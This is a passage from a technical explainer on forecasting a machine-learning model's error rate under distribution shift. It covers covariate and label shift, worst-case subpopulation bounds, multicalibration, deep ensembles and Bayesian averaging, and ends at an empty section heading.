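Developers can narrow such a range by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar inputs have similar chances of each answer. The assumption has to apply to p(y|x) and not to the conditional error r(x), because r(x) jumps wherever the model changes its answer. In the distance example, the curve is p(1|x) = σ(10x − 5), and a developer might have training data only below 0.25 and above 0.75. If the model switches from "no" to "yes" at 0.25, its conditional error jumps there from 7.6% to 92.4%, although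 the curve is smooth.

Suppose the developer assumes that the chance of "yes" changes by at most 2.5 percentage points for each step of 0.01 in x, which is the steepest slope of the true curve. The chance is 7.6% at x = 0.25 and 92.4% at x = 0.75, so at the midpoint it must lie between about 30% and 70%. The model's error there lies in the same range, whichever answer it gives. The developer can tell from this range that the gap is dangerous but cannot forecast the error precisely. Assuming too gentle a slope would give a narrower range that might not contain the true value, and data from outside the gap cannot rule out a steeper slope inside it.

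### What finite samples cost

Even when both conditions hold, the error rate can be impossible to estimate in practice. Suppose a million kinds of input are equally common in training. The model is always right on half of them and always wrong on the other half, with no pattern to which kinds it gets wrong. In use, only one half occurs. Here p(y|x) is fixed, the support condition holds and no importance weight exceeds 2, but the error rate in use is either 0 or 100%.

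To find out which, the developer needs at least one kind of input that appears in both the labelled training sample and the unlabelled test sample. With 100 inputs in each sample there are 10,000 pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the chance of at least one match is about 1%. With 1,000 inputs in each, it is about 63%. The sample size needed grows with the square root of the number of kinds. Unlabelled inputs can partly replace labelled ones, since 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled inputs also give a chance of about 63%.

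In 2012, Ben-David and Urner proved a hardness result of this type for domain adaptation, in which a developer uses labelled data from one population to train a model for another. Even when the weights are bounded and some very simple rule makes no errors on the test population, the total number of examples needed grows without limit with the number of possible inputs. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes their work among its hardness results and also covers how far unlabelled test data can replace labelled training data.

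These are worst cases, and real errors usually have some pattern. If each thousand neighbouring kinds in the example shared the same answer and the same error, there would be only 1,000 groups, and 100 inputs in each sample would almost certainly produce a match. But the number of groups rises steeply with the number of input variables. Ten variables with ten levels each make ten billion combinations, and a 63% chance of a match would require 100,000 inputs in each sample.

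### How often p(y|x) changes in real data

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on tabular data, where each input is a row of facts about a person or event. They built a testbed called WhyShift from five datasets of US census and traffic records, with seven settings and 169 pairs of training and test populations. In most settings, a model is trained on data from one place and tested on data from another. For example, a model trained on people in California predicts whether people in Puerto Rico earn more than $50,000.

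To find the cause of each accuracy drop, they weighted both samples towards the inputs that are common in both places. Any difference in error on these shared inputs comes from a change in p(y|x), and they attributed the rest of the drop to the change in the mix of inputs. This method requires labels from both places, so it can explain a loss but not forecast one.

In 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, the change in p(y|x) accounted for over half of the drop. The figure is 80% in the paper's introduction, and the paper gives 169 both as the number of all pairs and as the number with large drops. Either way, covariate shift was rarely the main cause. The table lists seven pairs that the researchers selected to show a range of shifts. R² measures how closely a straight line relates the accuracy of many different models in the first population to their accuracy in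 the second, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

| Prediction task and shift | Accuracy drop (points) | Share due to p(y given x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
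| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

By this estimate, a forecast for Puerto Rico based on the exact new mix of people, but assuming a fixed p(y|x), would miss about nine of the ten points of accuracy lost. In the last row, the researchers deliberately created a covariate shift by changing the share of people over 25 from 20% to 80% within one state.

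Wang, Liu and colleagues expanded the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs in the 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2023). Changes in p(y|x) were still the most common kind of shift.

These figures show how often the covariate shift assumption fails, but accuracy can still be identifiable when it does. Label shift, for example, changes p(y|x) but can leave accuracy identifiable. The same decomposition attributes 86% of the change in error during the influenza outbreak to the change in p(y|x), even though a developer who knew it was an outbreak could have forecast the 14% exactly. Some of the census shifts may be partly label shift, since the share of people earning over $50,000 varies by place.

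Whether p(y|x) stays fixed also depends on which populations are compared. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined five popular tabular benchmarks in which a model is trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, for instance trained on white men and tested on non-white women. The model did nearly as well on the smallest group as the best model for that group, which suggests that p(y|x) was similar in both groups.

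They conjecture that p(y|x) changes so often in tables because the tables leave out variables that affect the answer. In the running example of common and rare inputs, suppose the rare cases, with 30% error, are an even mixture of mild cases with 10% error and severe cases with 50%, and the record leaves out severity. At a new hospital, three quarters of the rare cases are severe, so the error on rare inputs is 40%, and the overall error rate is 19% instead of the 15% that a covariate-shift forecast would give. If the record included severity, p(y|x) would be the same at both hospitals and the forecast would be right.

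*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) applies this idea by encoding each row with a language model, together with background information about the place the row came from, which may make up for missing variables. But each added variable makes the support condition harder to meet. In the extreme case, the input includes the name of the place, and no training example from California can match an input from Puerto Rico.

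Liu, Wang and colleagues expect p(y|x) to be more stable for images and text than for tables, because the pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to decide the answer. But all their measurements were on tables. For images, the support condition is often the greater worry, as when new subtypes of a known class appear.

### Can the visible shift bound the hidden one?

In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) looked for a relation between the two kinds of change. They analysed 680 studies from large replication projects, in which research teams at 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses. Using results from one site to predict an experiment's average effect at another is much like predicting a model's average error on new data. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which measured covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

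Adjusting for covariates alone was not enough in their data either, and the resulting confidence intervals contained the other site's result less often than they should have. On a standardised scale, though, the change in the conditional distribution was usually no larger than the observed change in covariates. If this held for a model's errors, a developer could use the inputs to estimate how far p(y|x) might have moved and widen the forecast accordingly, so the clinic's 5-point allowance would be based on data instead of a guess.

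The evidence comes from experiments that teams designed to be as alike as possible, and the pattern can fail elsewhere. For example, a new definition of sepsis changes p(y|x) even if the patients stay the same.

### Population change and data faults together

Sometimes the data changes because the recording breaks, while the population stays the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If users listen less, their recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If a software fault prevents the system from matching users to their listening records, the system fills in zeros. Recorded activity falls in the same way, but users are no more likely to leave than before.

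The same recorded shift can raise the error rate by different amounts, depending on its cause. For example, if 10% of users are inactive and 60% of those leave, while 10% of active users leave, a model that predicts that inactive users will leave and active users will stay has an error rate of 13%. Then the recorded share of inactive users rises to 55%. If half of the active users really have become inactive, and now leave as often as other inactive users, the error rate is 26.5%. If they are still active but a fault has hidden their activity, the error rate is 49%, because most of the users the model expects to leave will stay.

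Leest and colleagues simulated both causes on a public dataset and estimated the model's F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of actual leavers the model identifies. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. Optimal transport pairs each current record with a similar labelled record from the past and copies its label, which assumes that the way the data were recorded changed but the outcomes did not. The table gives each estimate's average error over 30 runs.

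| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording, for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, each did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. The near-perfect result for importance weighting should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers simulated the change in behaviour by sampling low-activity users more often, which keeps p(y|x) fixed by design. Real users who lose interest may not behave like those who were never very active.

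The proposed remedy is to look for evidence beyond the inputs. A log of which records failed to match can reveal the fault. Engineers can then reproduce the fault on old data with known answers and reweight those data for any change in the population. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, handling the fault and the population change separately generally improved the accuracy estimates. The approach works only for the parts of the system that engineers monitor, so an unlogged fault still looks like a change in the population.

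### Regularities of trained models and natural shifts

Proposition 1 covers arbitrary classifiers and unrestricted shifts. In practice, developers train classifiers to be accurate, and only some shifts occur, so methods that exploit regularities in either could still work well. Garg and colleagues propose one such method, average thresholded confidence, which estimates accuracy from how many of the new inputs receive high confidence. Its average error was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most of their benchmarks, but ranged from about 7 to 18 points on image datasets with new subtypes of known classes, where the support condition fails.

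Good training alone does not remove the ambiguity. The classifier in the proof is unusual, but the clinic's model is the most accurate possible for its training population, since 75% of patients with a fever have influenza and only 12.5% of those without a fever do. Its error rate in use could still be 22.25% or 14%. A reliable forecast must therefore depend on a regularity that at least partly concerns the shifts, and a method's success on a benchmark is evidence about the shifts in that benchmark.

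One proposed regularity is that models' accuracy on one population rises linearly with their accuracy on another. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a strong linear trend. In the WhyShift settings above, the trend was fairly strong for the two shifts that mainly changed the mix of inputs (R² of 0.75 and 0.84), but weaker for the five where p(y|x) had changed more (R² between 0.04 and 0.51). The trend is therefore least reliable under the shifts that covariate-based forecasts also miss.

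Methods for predicting accuracy have also succeeded in a narrower range of settings than their number suggests. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *ODP Bench* that earlier tests followed inconsistent protocols and that most covered few real shifts. Garg and colleagues tested on images and text, where p(y|x) is probably more stable than in tabular data. Their low errors are a good reason to try such a method on a new image collection, but a much weaker reason to rely on it for hospital records.

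A small number of labels from the test population can distinguish covariate shift from label shift when unlabelled inputs can't, however many there are. In the clinic, 61.25% of patients have influenza under covariate shift and 80% under label shift, so confirmed diagnoses for 100 patients would identify the right explanation about 98 times in 100. Using the same diagnoses to measure the model's error rate directly would give an estimate accurate only to within about 8 percentage points. Inferring the error rate from the identified shift is more precise, but it requires one of the two explanations to be true, while the direct measurement is valid even if neither is.

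## How much must be known about the test inputs

We assume from here on that p(y|x) stays fixed, so the conditional error r(x) is the same in use as in training. A forecast of the error rate then depends on what the developer knows about the test population q. The table gives the possible error rates at several levels of knowledge for the running example. In that example, the model errs on 5% of common inputs and 30% of rare inputs, and the share of rare inputs rises from 10% to 40%. The last two rows are 95% intervals.

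| What the developer knows about q | Error rate in use |
|---|---|
| It contains no new kinds of input | 5% to 30% |
| No input is more than four times as common as in training | 5% to 15% |
| Rare inputs make up between 20% and 50% | 10% to 17.5% |
| A published table gives the share of rare inputs as 40% | 15% |
| 1,000 unlabelled inputs | 14.2% to 15.8% |
| 100 labelled inputs | 8% to 22% |

Every row except the last requires a known r and a fixed p(y|x). The last row, which uses labelled inputs, requires neither, so it can still give the better forecast despite its wider interval.

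If the shift is unlimited, the range runs from the lowest value of r to the highest, so it is especially wide for a model that is almost always right on some inputs and little better than guessing on others.

### A limit on the size of the shift

A developer may be willing to assume that no input becomes more than a certain number of times as common as in training. Write this limit as 1/α, so that w(x) ≤ 1/α for every x. Then αq(x) never exceeds p(x), and the training population splits into a share α that is distributed like q and a remainder q′:

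p(x) = α q(x) + (1 − α) q′(x)

A limit of 4 therefore allows exactly those test populations that could make up a quarter or more of the training population. In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) define the test populations in this second way and look for the highest error rate any of them can have.

The answer is the average of r over the worst share α of the training population. To see why, let η be the cut-off that separates the worst share α of training inputs, ranked by r, from the rest. Since the weights average to one,

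E_p[w r] = η + E_p[w (r − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_p[max(r − η, 0)]

The inequality holds because w is always between 0 and 1/α. The two sides are equal when w is 1/α above the cut-off and 0 below it, with enough weight on inputs exactly at the cut-off to make up the share α. These weights give the average over only the worst share α, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk.

With a limit of 4 in the running example, the worst quarter of the training population consists of all the rare inputs (10% of the population) and some of the common ones (15% of the population). Its error rate is (0.10 × 30% + 0.15 × 5%) / 0.25 = 15%, so the example's actual shift is as harmful as any shift within that limit. With a limit of 10, the worst tenth consists entirely of rare inputs and the error rate is 30%. Between limits of 1 and 10, the worst-case error rate is 5% + 2.5% × the limit.

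Any particular limit is hard to justify in advance. Li and colleagues suggest choosing α from the size of a known group, such as the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which was 5% of one dataset. Or a developer can choose the highest acceptable error rate and work out the smallest α that keeps the worst case below it. In the running example, a maximum of 10% gives a limit of 2 and an α of 50%. This model is fragile, because even a group making up nearly half of the training population could have an error rate above 10%.

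Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, also start from an acceptable loss. They define a system's stability as the smallest shift that raises its average loss to that level. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q(x) ln w(x), which is zero when nothing changes. In the running example, reaching a 10% error rate takes a divergence of 0.04, and reaching 15% takes 0.31. They argue that analysts can set a tolerable loss more easily than a plausible size of shift. They compare the approach to the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which became credible partly because only an unrealistically strong hidden cause could otherwise have explained the link.

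A divergence of 0.31 means little on its own, though, so someone still has to judge whether a shift that large is likely. Stability is more useful for comparing models. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare services. The models were almost equally accurate on new data from 2015, but their accuracy differed sharply in later years.

They also prove that stability against large losses can take far more data to estimate, whatever method the analyst uses. The proof concerns losses with no upper limit, so it does not apply directly to an error rate, which cannot exceed 100%. However, a small group with many errors still supplies few examples to estimate from.

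### Estimating r for the worst case

Developers observe only whether the model was right on each labelled case, not r(x) itself. Li and colleagues use part of the held-out labelled data to train a second model, which predicts the first model's loss from chosen attributes, such as age or region. They apply it to the remaining cases and average over the share α with the highest predicted loss. They then swap the parts of the data and repeat.

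The second model is necessary because a developer who used the worst observed outcomes directly would mistake bad luck for a high r. In the running example, 7.5% of training cases are errors, so the worst tenth of the observed outcomes would have an error rate of 75%, while the correct worst case is 30%.

Mistakes in the second model bias the estimate. Li and colleagues correct for this by adding the average gap between actual and predicted loss in the worst group. The corrected estimate is essentially the observed error rate among the cases that the second model ranks worst. If the ranking is imperfect, some of these cases are not among the worst, so the estimate tends to be too low.

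Small groups also make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 labelled cases and an α of 5%, the estimate depends on only 50 of them. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of clinical models, reports that its estimates were imprecise because its subgroups were small and had few of the outcomes of interest.

### A test on satellite images

Li and colleagues tested whether worst-case estimates from old data can identify the model that will do best on new data. They compared four neural networks that sort satellite images into 62 types of land use. For each network, they estimated the worst-case cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. The estimates used 11,483 images from 2013 or earlier and attributes such as location, date and cloud cover. They then tested the networks on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018.

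| Network | Accuracy, old images | Loss, old images | Accuracy, new images | Loss, new images | Accuracy, new images of Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 2.84 | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 3.50 | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 2.94 | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 3.55 | 31% |

A developer who looked only at average loss on the old images would have chosen DenseNet IRM, which was the least accurate on the new ones. CLIP WiSE-FT had by far the lowest worst-case loss on the old images, and its lead grew as α shrank. It was also the most accurate on the new images, both overall and in Africa, where all four networks had their lowest accuracy.

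This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only four networks, and earlier work had already found that CLIP models, which learn from 400 million image-text pairs, perform unusually well on new image collections. The estimates ranked the networks but did not forecast how far accuracy would fall, because nobody could know in advance which α would match 2016 to 2018.

### Pessimism and named attributes

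Worst-case estimates can be too pessimistic to act on. Li and colleagues analysed 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can vary tenfold between patients, and let the worst case depend on every recorded attribute. For the worst 5% of patients, the squared error of the predicted doses was up to six times the average. A hospital could not tell from that figure whether its own patients would resemble this 5%.

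Some worst cases are also implausible. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) gives an example in which clinicians order a laboratory test for 27% of healthy patients and 73% of sick ones. If only test ordering can change, the worst case for any share below 27% is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones.

The usual approach is to name what may change and hold everything else fixed. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) ask the user to list the mutable variables, which may change, and the immutable ones, which may not. Their method then finds the worst subsample of a given size in which the immutable variables have the same distribution as in the full sample. Li and colleagues dispute the proof that the method's estimator corrects for errors in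 the fitted models.

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a sepsis model from one hospital, where clinicians ordered a certain laboratory test for 11% of emergency patients. They let test ordering change but held demographics and disease status fixed. A second hospital with similar patients had an ordering rate of 23%, the same as the rate among the worst 39% of the first hospital's patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that 39% and well inside the estimate's 95% interval.

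However, accuracy is an insensitive measure here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. A model that never predicted sepsis would have been about 98% accurate in every subsample. The researchers also needed the second hospital's ordering rate to know which share to look at. The shift was not strictly a covariate shift, because a test order is weaker evidence of sepsis where clinicians test more widely. The method can handle some changes in p(y|x), but only if the user identifies their causes.

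Thams and colleagues instead limit how much each named probability can change. In one experiment, they trained a network to classify gender from computer-generated faces and allowed 31 probabilities to change, such as the probability that an older woman is bald. Within a small limit on the combined change, the worst case they found reduced average accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4%. They estimated 86.3% using only data from the original population. In a typical run, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the shift reduced accuracy more than any of 400 random shifts of the same size. With a limit four times as large, accuracy fell by 23% on average, so the result depends heavily on the limit even when the attributes are named.

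A worst-case forecast that allows for a broad set of changes is often uninformative. Naming the attributes that may change narrows the forecast range, but the true error rate can fall outside that range if something else changes. Suppose that half of the patients in the running example's training population are over 65, and that rare cases make up 16% of this group and 4% of younger patients. The error rate is then 9% for older patients and 6% for younger ones. A developer who names age as the only attribute that may change will forecast an error rate between 6% and 9%. If rare cases rise to 40% of all patients for some other reason, such as a new referral policy, the true error rate is 15%. Thams and colleagues warn of this kind of false confidence.

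### Published statistics

Hospitals can rarely share patient records, but they often publish summaries of their patients. In a *Call for collaborators* on the forum of OHDSI, a network of health-data researchers, El-Hay and Yanover describe a way to use these summaries. They reweight the patients in their own dataset until its statistics match those another site has published, typically in the first table of a paper. They then measure the model's performance on the reweighted patients.

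*Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics* (2022) reports that the estimate is usually much closer than the original figure to the model's actual performance at the other site. A larger benchmark by El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, found that 95% of the AUROC estimates were within 0.03 of the true value. An error of 0.03 is small compared with the differences between hospitals for Epic's first sepsis model. But the estimates of calibration-in-the-large, which compares average predicted risk with the observed rate, were less accurate, with 95% falling within 0.08 of the true value.

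Published averages can leave out how attributes combine. Suppose the rare inputs in the running example are patients who are both over 65 and diabetic, and the other hospital reports that 40% of its patients are over 65 and 40% are diabetic. Anywhere from 0% to 40% of its patients could be both, so the error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If the two attributes were independent, it would be 9%. Many sets of weights match the published figures, and the estimate depends on which set the method uses.

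With an unlabelled test sample, a developer can resolve this ambiguity by counting the patients with both attributes. But the forecast still depends on how well the developer knows r. If 1,000 labelled training cases include 100 rare ones, the 30% error rate on rare inputs is uncertain by about 9 points either way. Even with perfect knowledge of q, the 15% forecast is then uncertain by about 3.7 points.

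### What a few labels are worth

Labelled cases from the test population measure the error rate directly. If the true error rate is 15%, the 95% interval from n randomly chosen cases is about

15% ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / n)

Accuracy estimated from labeled cases in the new population has a margin of error of ±7 points with 100 cases and ±3.5 points with 400. So 400 new labels give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 labels from the old population combined with perfect knowledge of q, the new population's input distribution. The estimate from new labels also stays valid if the definition of the disease changes or a new kind of input appears.

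A small labelled sample can also serve as an alarm. Suppose a developer labels 100 cases and treats 13 or more errors as a sign that the error rate has risen above 7.5%. The false alarm rate is below 5%, and the alarm detects a rise to 15% about three times in four. With 400 cases and a similar false alarm rate, it would almost always detect that rise.

Labeling a random sample of test inputs gives a better estimate of accuracy than a label-free method whenever the method's assumptions cause larger errors than random sampling does. With 100 labels, the estimate is off by an average of about 3 percentage points when the model's error rate is 15%, and by an average of no more than about 4 points at any error rate. Average thresholded confidence, the label-free method that Garg and colleagues proposed, has roughly comparable errors on most of their benchmarks. On new subtypes of known classes,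 100 labels would have given a much better estimate.

These figures hold only if the labelled cases are a random sample of the test population. If clinicians check only the cases that look doubtful, the error rate among those cases will be higher than in the population as a whole. A developer who knows that 40% of inputs are rare can label 50 rare and 50 common ones, then weight the two groups' results by 40% and 60%. This narrows the interval from ±7 to about ±6.2 points, still without assuming that p(y|x) is fixed.

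For rare outcomes, a few hundred labels may not be enough. A common rule of thumb in clinical validation is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without. At the first hospital in the study by Subbaswamy and colleagues, where 2.1% of patients had sepsis, meeting that threshold would take nearly 4,800 labelled patients.

Labels can also arrive too late. Leest and colleagues note that a bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation or a disputed payment, and that a loan may default only months after approval. Dolin and colleagues list delayed, costly and entirely missing labels as obstacles to monitoring clinical models, and suggest choosing which cases to label so that fewer are needed. If the model is already in use, 400 labelled cases at a 15% error rate include about 60 errors that may have affected someone.

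The first labels to arrive can be misleading too. Defaults are overrepresented among them, because a loan that defaults in its second month gets its label at once, while a loan repaid in full gets one only at the end of its term. If the bank waits until all the loans have ended, it gets an unbiased error rate for those borrowers, but the population of borrowers may have changed by then.

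## When an uncertainty estimate stays right on a new population

Most of the forecasts so far assumed that the conditional error r(x) was known. In practice a developer has only an uncertainty estimate r̂(x), the predicted probability that the model is wrong on input x. This estimate can be calibrated on the training population and still be wrong on a new one. Of the two calibrated models compared earlier, one assigns 92.5% confidence to every input, so its r̂ stays at 7.5% and fails to predict the rise in error to 15%. The other uses separate confidence levels for common and rare inputs and predicts the rise correctly.

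### The condition for a right forecast

Averaging r̂ over the test population gives the forecast. Its error follows from the same reweighting as before:

E_q[r̂] − E_q[r] = E_p[w (r̂ − r)]

The forecast is right on average for q exactly when E_p[w (r̂ − r)] = 0. If r̂ is right on average in training, the left side equals Cov_p(w, r̂ − r), so errors in r̂ bias the forecast only to the extent that they correlate with w. The constant estimate is 2.5 points too high on common inputs and 22.5 points too low on rare ones. Weighted for the test population, the average error is 0.9 × 2/3 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 4 × 22.5 = −7.5 points.

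Calibration in training means that among training inputs with the same r̂, the average of r equals r̂. This guarantees the condition when a shift changes how many inputs receive each score but not the mix of inputs with that score, so the forecast stays right. The model with two confidence levels meets the condition because the shift changes only the share of rare inputs.

It would fail if the shift happened within the rare group. In the earlier example, severe cases rose from half to three quarters of the rare ones at a new hospital, and the true error rate was 19% instead of the forecast 15%. The record in that example didn't include severity, so p(y|x) changed. If the record includes severity but the estimate doesn't use it, p(y|x) stays the same and the failure comes from the estimate.

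### Multicalibration and universal adaptability

A developer who does not know w in advance can require the condition to hold for many weights at once. This is multicalibration. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define it for a class C of weight functions c, each with values between −1 and 1. Applied to an error forecast, their definition requires

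|E_p[c (r̂ − r)]| ≤ ε for every c in C

The condition is ordinary calibration if the functions c can depend only on the forecast. Letting them also depend on the input extends it to subgroups such as severe cases. When a test population's weight w never exceeds W and w/W belongs to C, the forecast for that population is off by at most W × ε. For example, if the weights go up to 4 and ε is 1 point, the forecast is off by at most 4 points.

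Multicalibration comes from research on algorithmic fairness, where it protects subgroups from miscalibrated predictions. In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) connected it to the problem of estimating an average outcome in many populations from labelled data on one. The usual method, propensity scoring, estimates how likely each input is to come from one population rather than the other and reweights the labelled data accordingly. This has to be repeated for every new population. A universally adaptable predictor is trained once, and *Multi-CATE* (2024) describes its aim as a small bias on any population within a broad class of unknown shifts. *HappyMap* (2023) states that a predictor multicalibrated over a class of propensity weights gives estimates that are competitive with the best weighting in that class. If the outcome is whether a model is wrong, the estimated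 average is that model's error rate, so the same method can forecast accuracy. The developer still needs the new inputs, or their distribution, to average over.

The guarantee depends on which weights the class C contains. If w is missing from C but a similar weight w̃ satisfies the condition, the remaining error can be as large as E_p|w − w̃|. Suppose C distinguishes rare from common inputs but not severe from mild ones. The new hospital's weights are 2/3 for common, 2 for mild and 6 for severe cases, and the closest weight in the class gives every rare case 4. The bound is 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, or 20 points. The actual error is 4 points, so the bound holds but is loose.

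The amount of labelled data also limits which weight functions the class can include. With 100,000 labelled examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, lets a developer check a fixed estimate against 100 weight functions at once to within 1.3 points, with 95% confidence. Checking a million functions widens the margin only to 1.9 points. But if a test population has weights of up to 4, either margin is four times as wide, so large shifts towards small groups widen the margin far more than a long list of groups does.

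Weighting the inputs cannot help where there is no training data or where p(y|x) changes. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends the idea to changes in p(y|x), but the class must then contain ratios that depend on the answers as well as the inputs, and unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine these ratios. The practical record is good under covariate shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites work in which multicalibrated predictors matched and often beat propensity reweighting, both overall and in subgroups.

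### Softmax confidence and deep ensembles

Few developers check for multicalibration. They usually use the estimate the model already gives, most often softmax confidence. Training fits this confidence to the probability of each class on inputs from p, but does nothing to lower it on inputs outside p's support. Whether it falls there depends on how the network extrapolates.

Temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out data. If two classes have logits 3 apart, the confidence is 95%, and a temperature of 2 reduces it to 82%. This can correct general overconfidence on the training population, but it cannot make an estimate higher for severe cases than for mild ones if their logits do not already differ.

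A deep ensemble averages several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. If five networks give "cat" probabilities of 99%, 99%, 99%, 20% and 20%, the ensemble's confidence is 67%. For numerical predictions, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic estimate rises outside the support of the training data only if the networks extrapolate differently, and networks that have all learned the same misleading cue will give the same wrong answer. Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that takes less compute, uses one network, switches off random units on each of many passes, and averages the results.

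In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of these methods under shift. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks from a table of 39 features, replacing categories in the table with random ones.

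They measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups of inputs with similar confidence. If we forecast accuracy on a population by averaging confidence, the forecast is off by at most the ECE on that population, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE, in percentage points, across the shifted versions of each dataset.

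| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

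On images, ensembles gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates under the heavier shifts, and most of the gain came from the first five networks. Making a single network larger did not help. Temperature scaling worked on the original data and under small shifts but fell behind as the shift grew. On the click data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction, and the ensemble's advantage in ECE disappeared. Randomizing the categories may break the link between a record and its outcome, so the click test probably mixes covariate shift with a change in p(y|x).

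High confidence was also unreliable when inputs came from new classes. In a test that mixed bacterial DNA from ten known classes with DNA from unfamiliar ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the inputs it classified with at least 90% confidence.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, but adds that their apparent advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated.

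### Bayesian averaging

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the training data D to a posterior. Its prediction averages over every setting of the weights W:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x, W) p(W|D) dW

Parameter settings that fit the training data should disagree more on inputs far from that data, and this disagreement should raise the uncertainty. Averaging the predictions of all plausible settings exactly is infeasible for neural networks. Variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout approximate this average crudely, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples the posterior distribution over settings much more faithfully but needs far more computation.

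Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, that better sampling can give worse behaviour under shift. On original CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian network sampled by HMC was more than 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network of the same design. On heavily pixelated versions, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the ordinary network. When small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on photographed house numbers, the Bayesian ones were nearly 20 points less accurate than the ordinary ones.

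The cause is easiest to see in the digit images, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has the value zero, so the weights that multiply it have no effect on the training predictions. The data gives no information about those weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens 100 such pixels to a value of 1, it adds the sum of 100 random weights to the input of each neuron in the first layer. With a prior standard deviation of α, that sum has a standard deviation of 10α, which can be much larger than the signal from the digit. Ordinary training includes a penalty on large weights, which pushes the unused weights to zero, so the same noise has no effect.

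Izmailov and colleagues prove that this happens for any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, not just for single pixels. This explains why noise reduced accuracy the most, while rotating or shifting the digits, which mostly preserves such patterns, had little effect. It also explains why deep ensembles, which average ordinary trained networks, lost less accuracy. A prior that gives the first layer little variance in those directions recovered much of the lost accuracy, though not under every corruption.

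These accuracy figures show that the choice of uncertainty method can change r itself. They don't show whether the uncertainty rose with the errors, though random weights might well have made the sampled networks disagree. A Bayesian average may predict its own errors on noisy images and still be a worse model to deploy than a network that doesn't use one.

### Distance-aware networks

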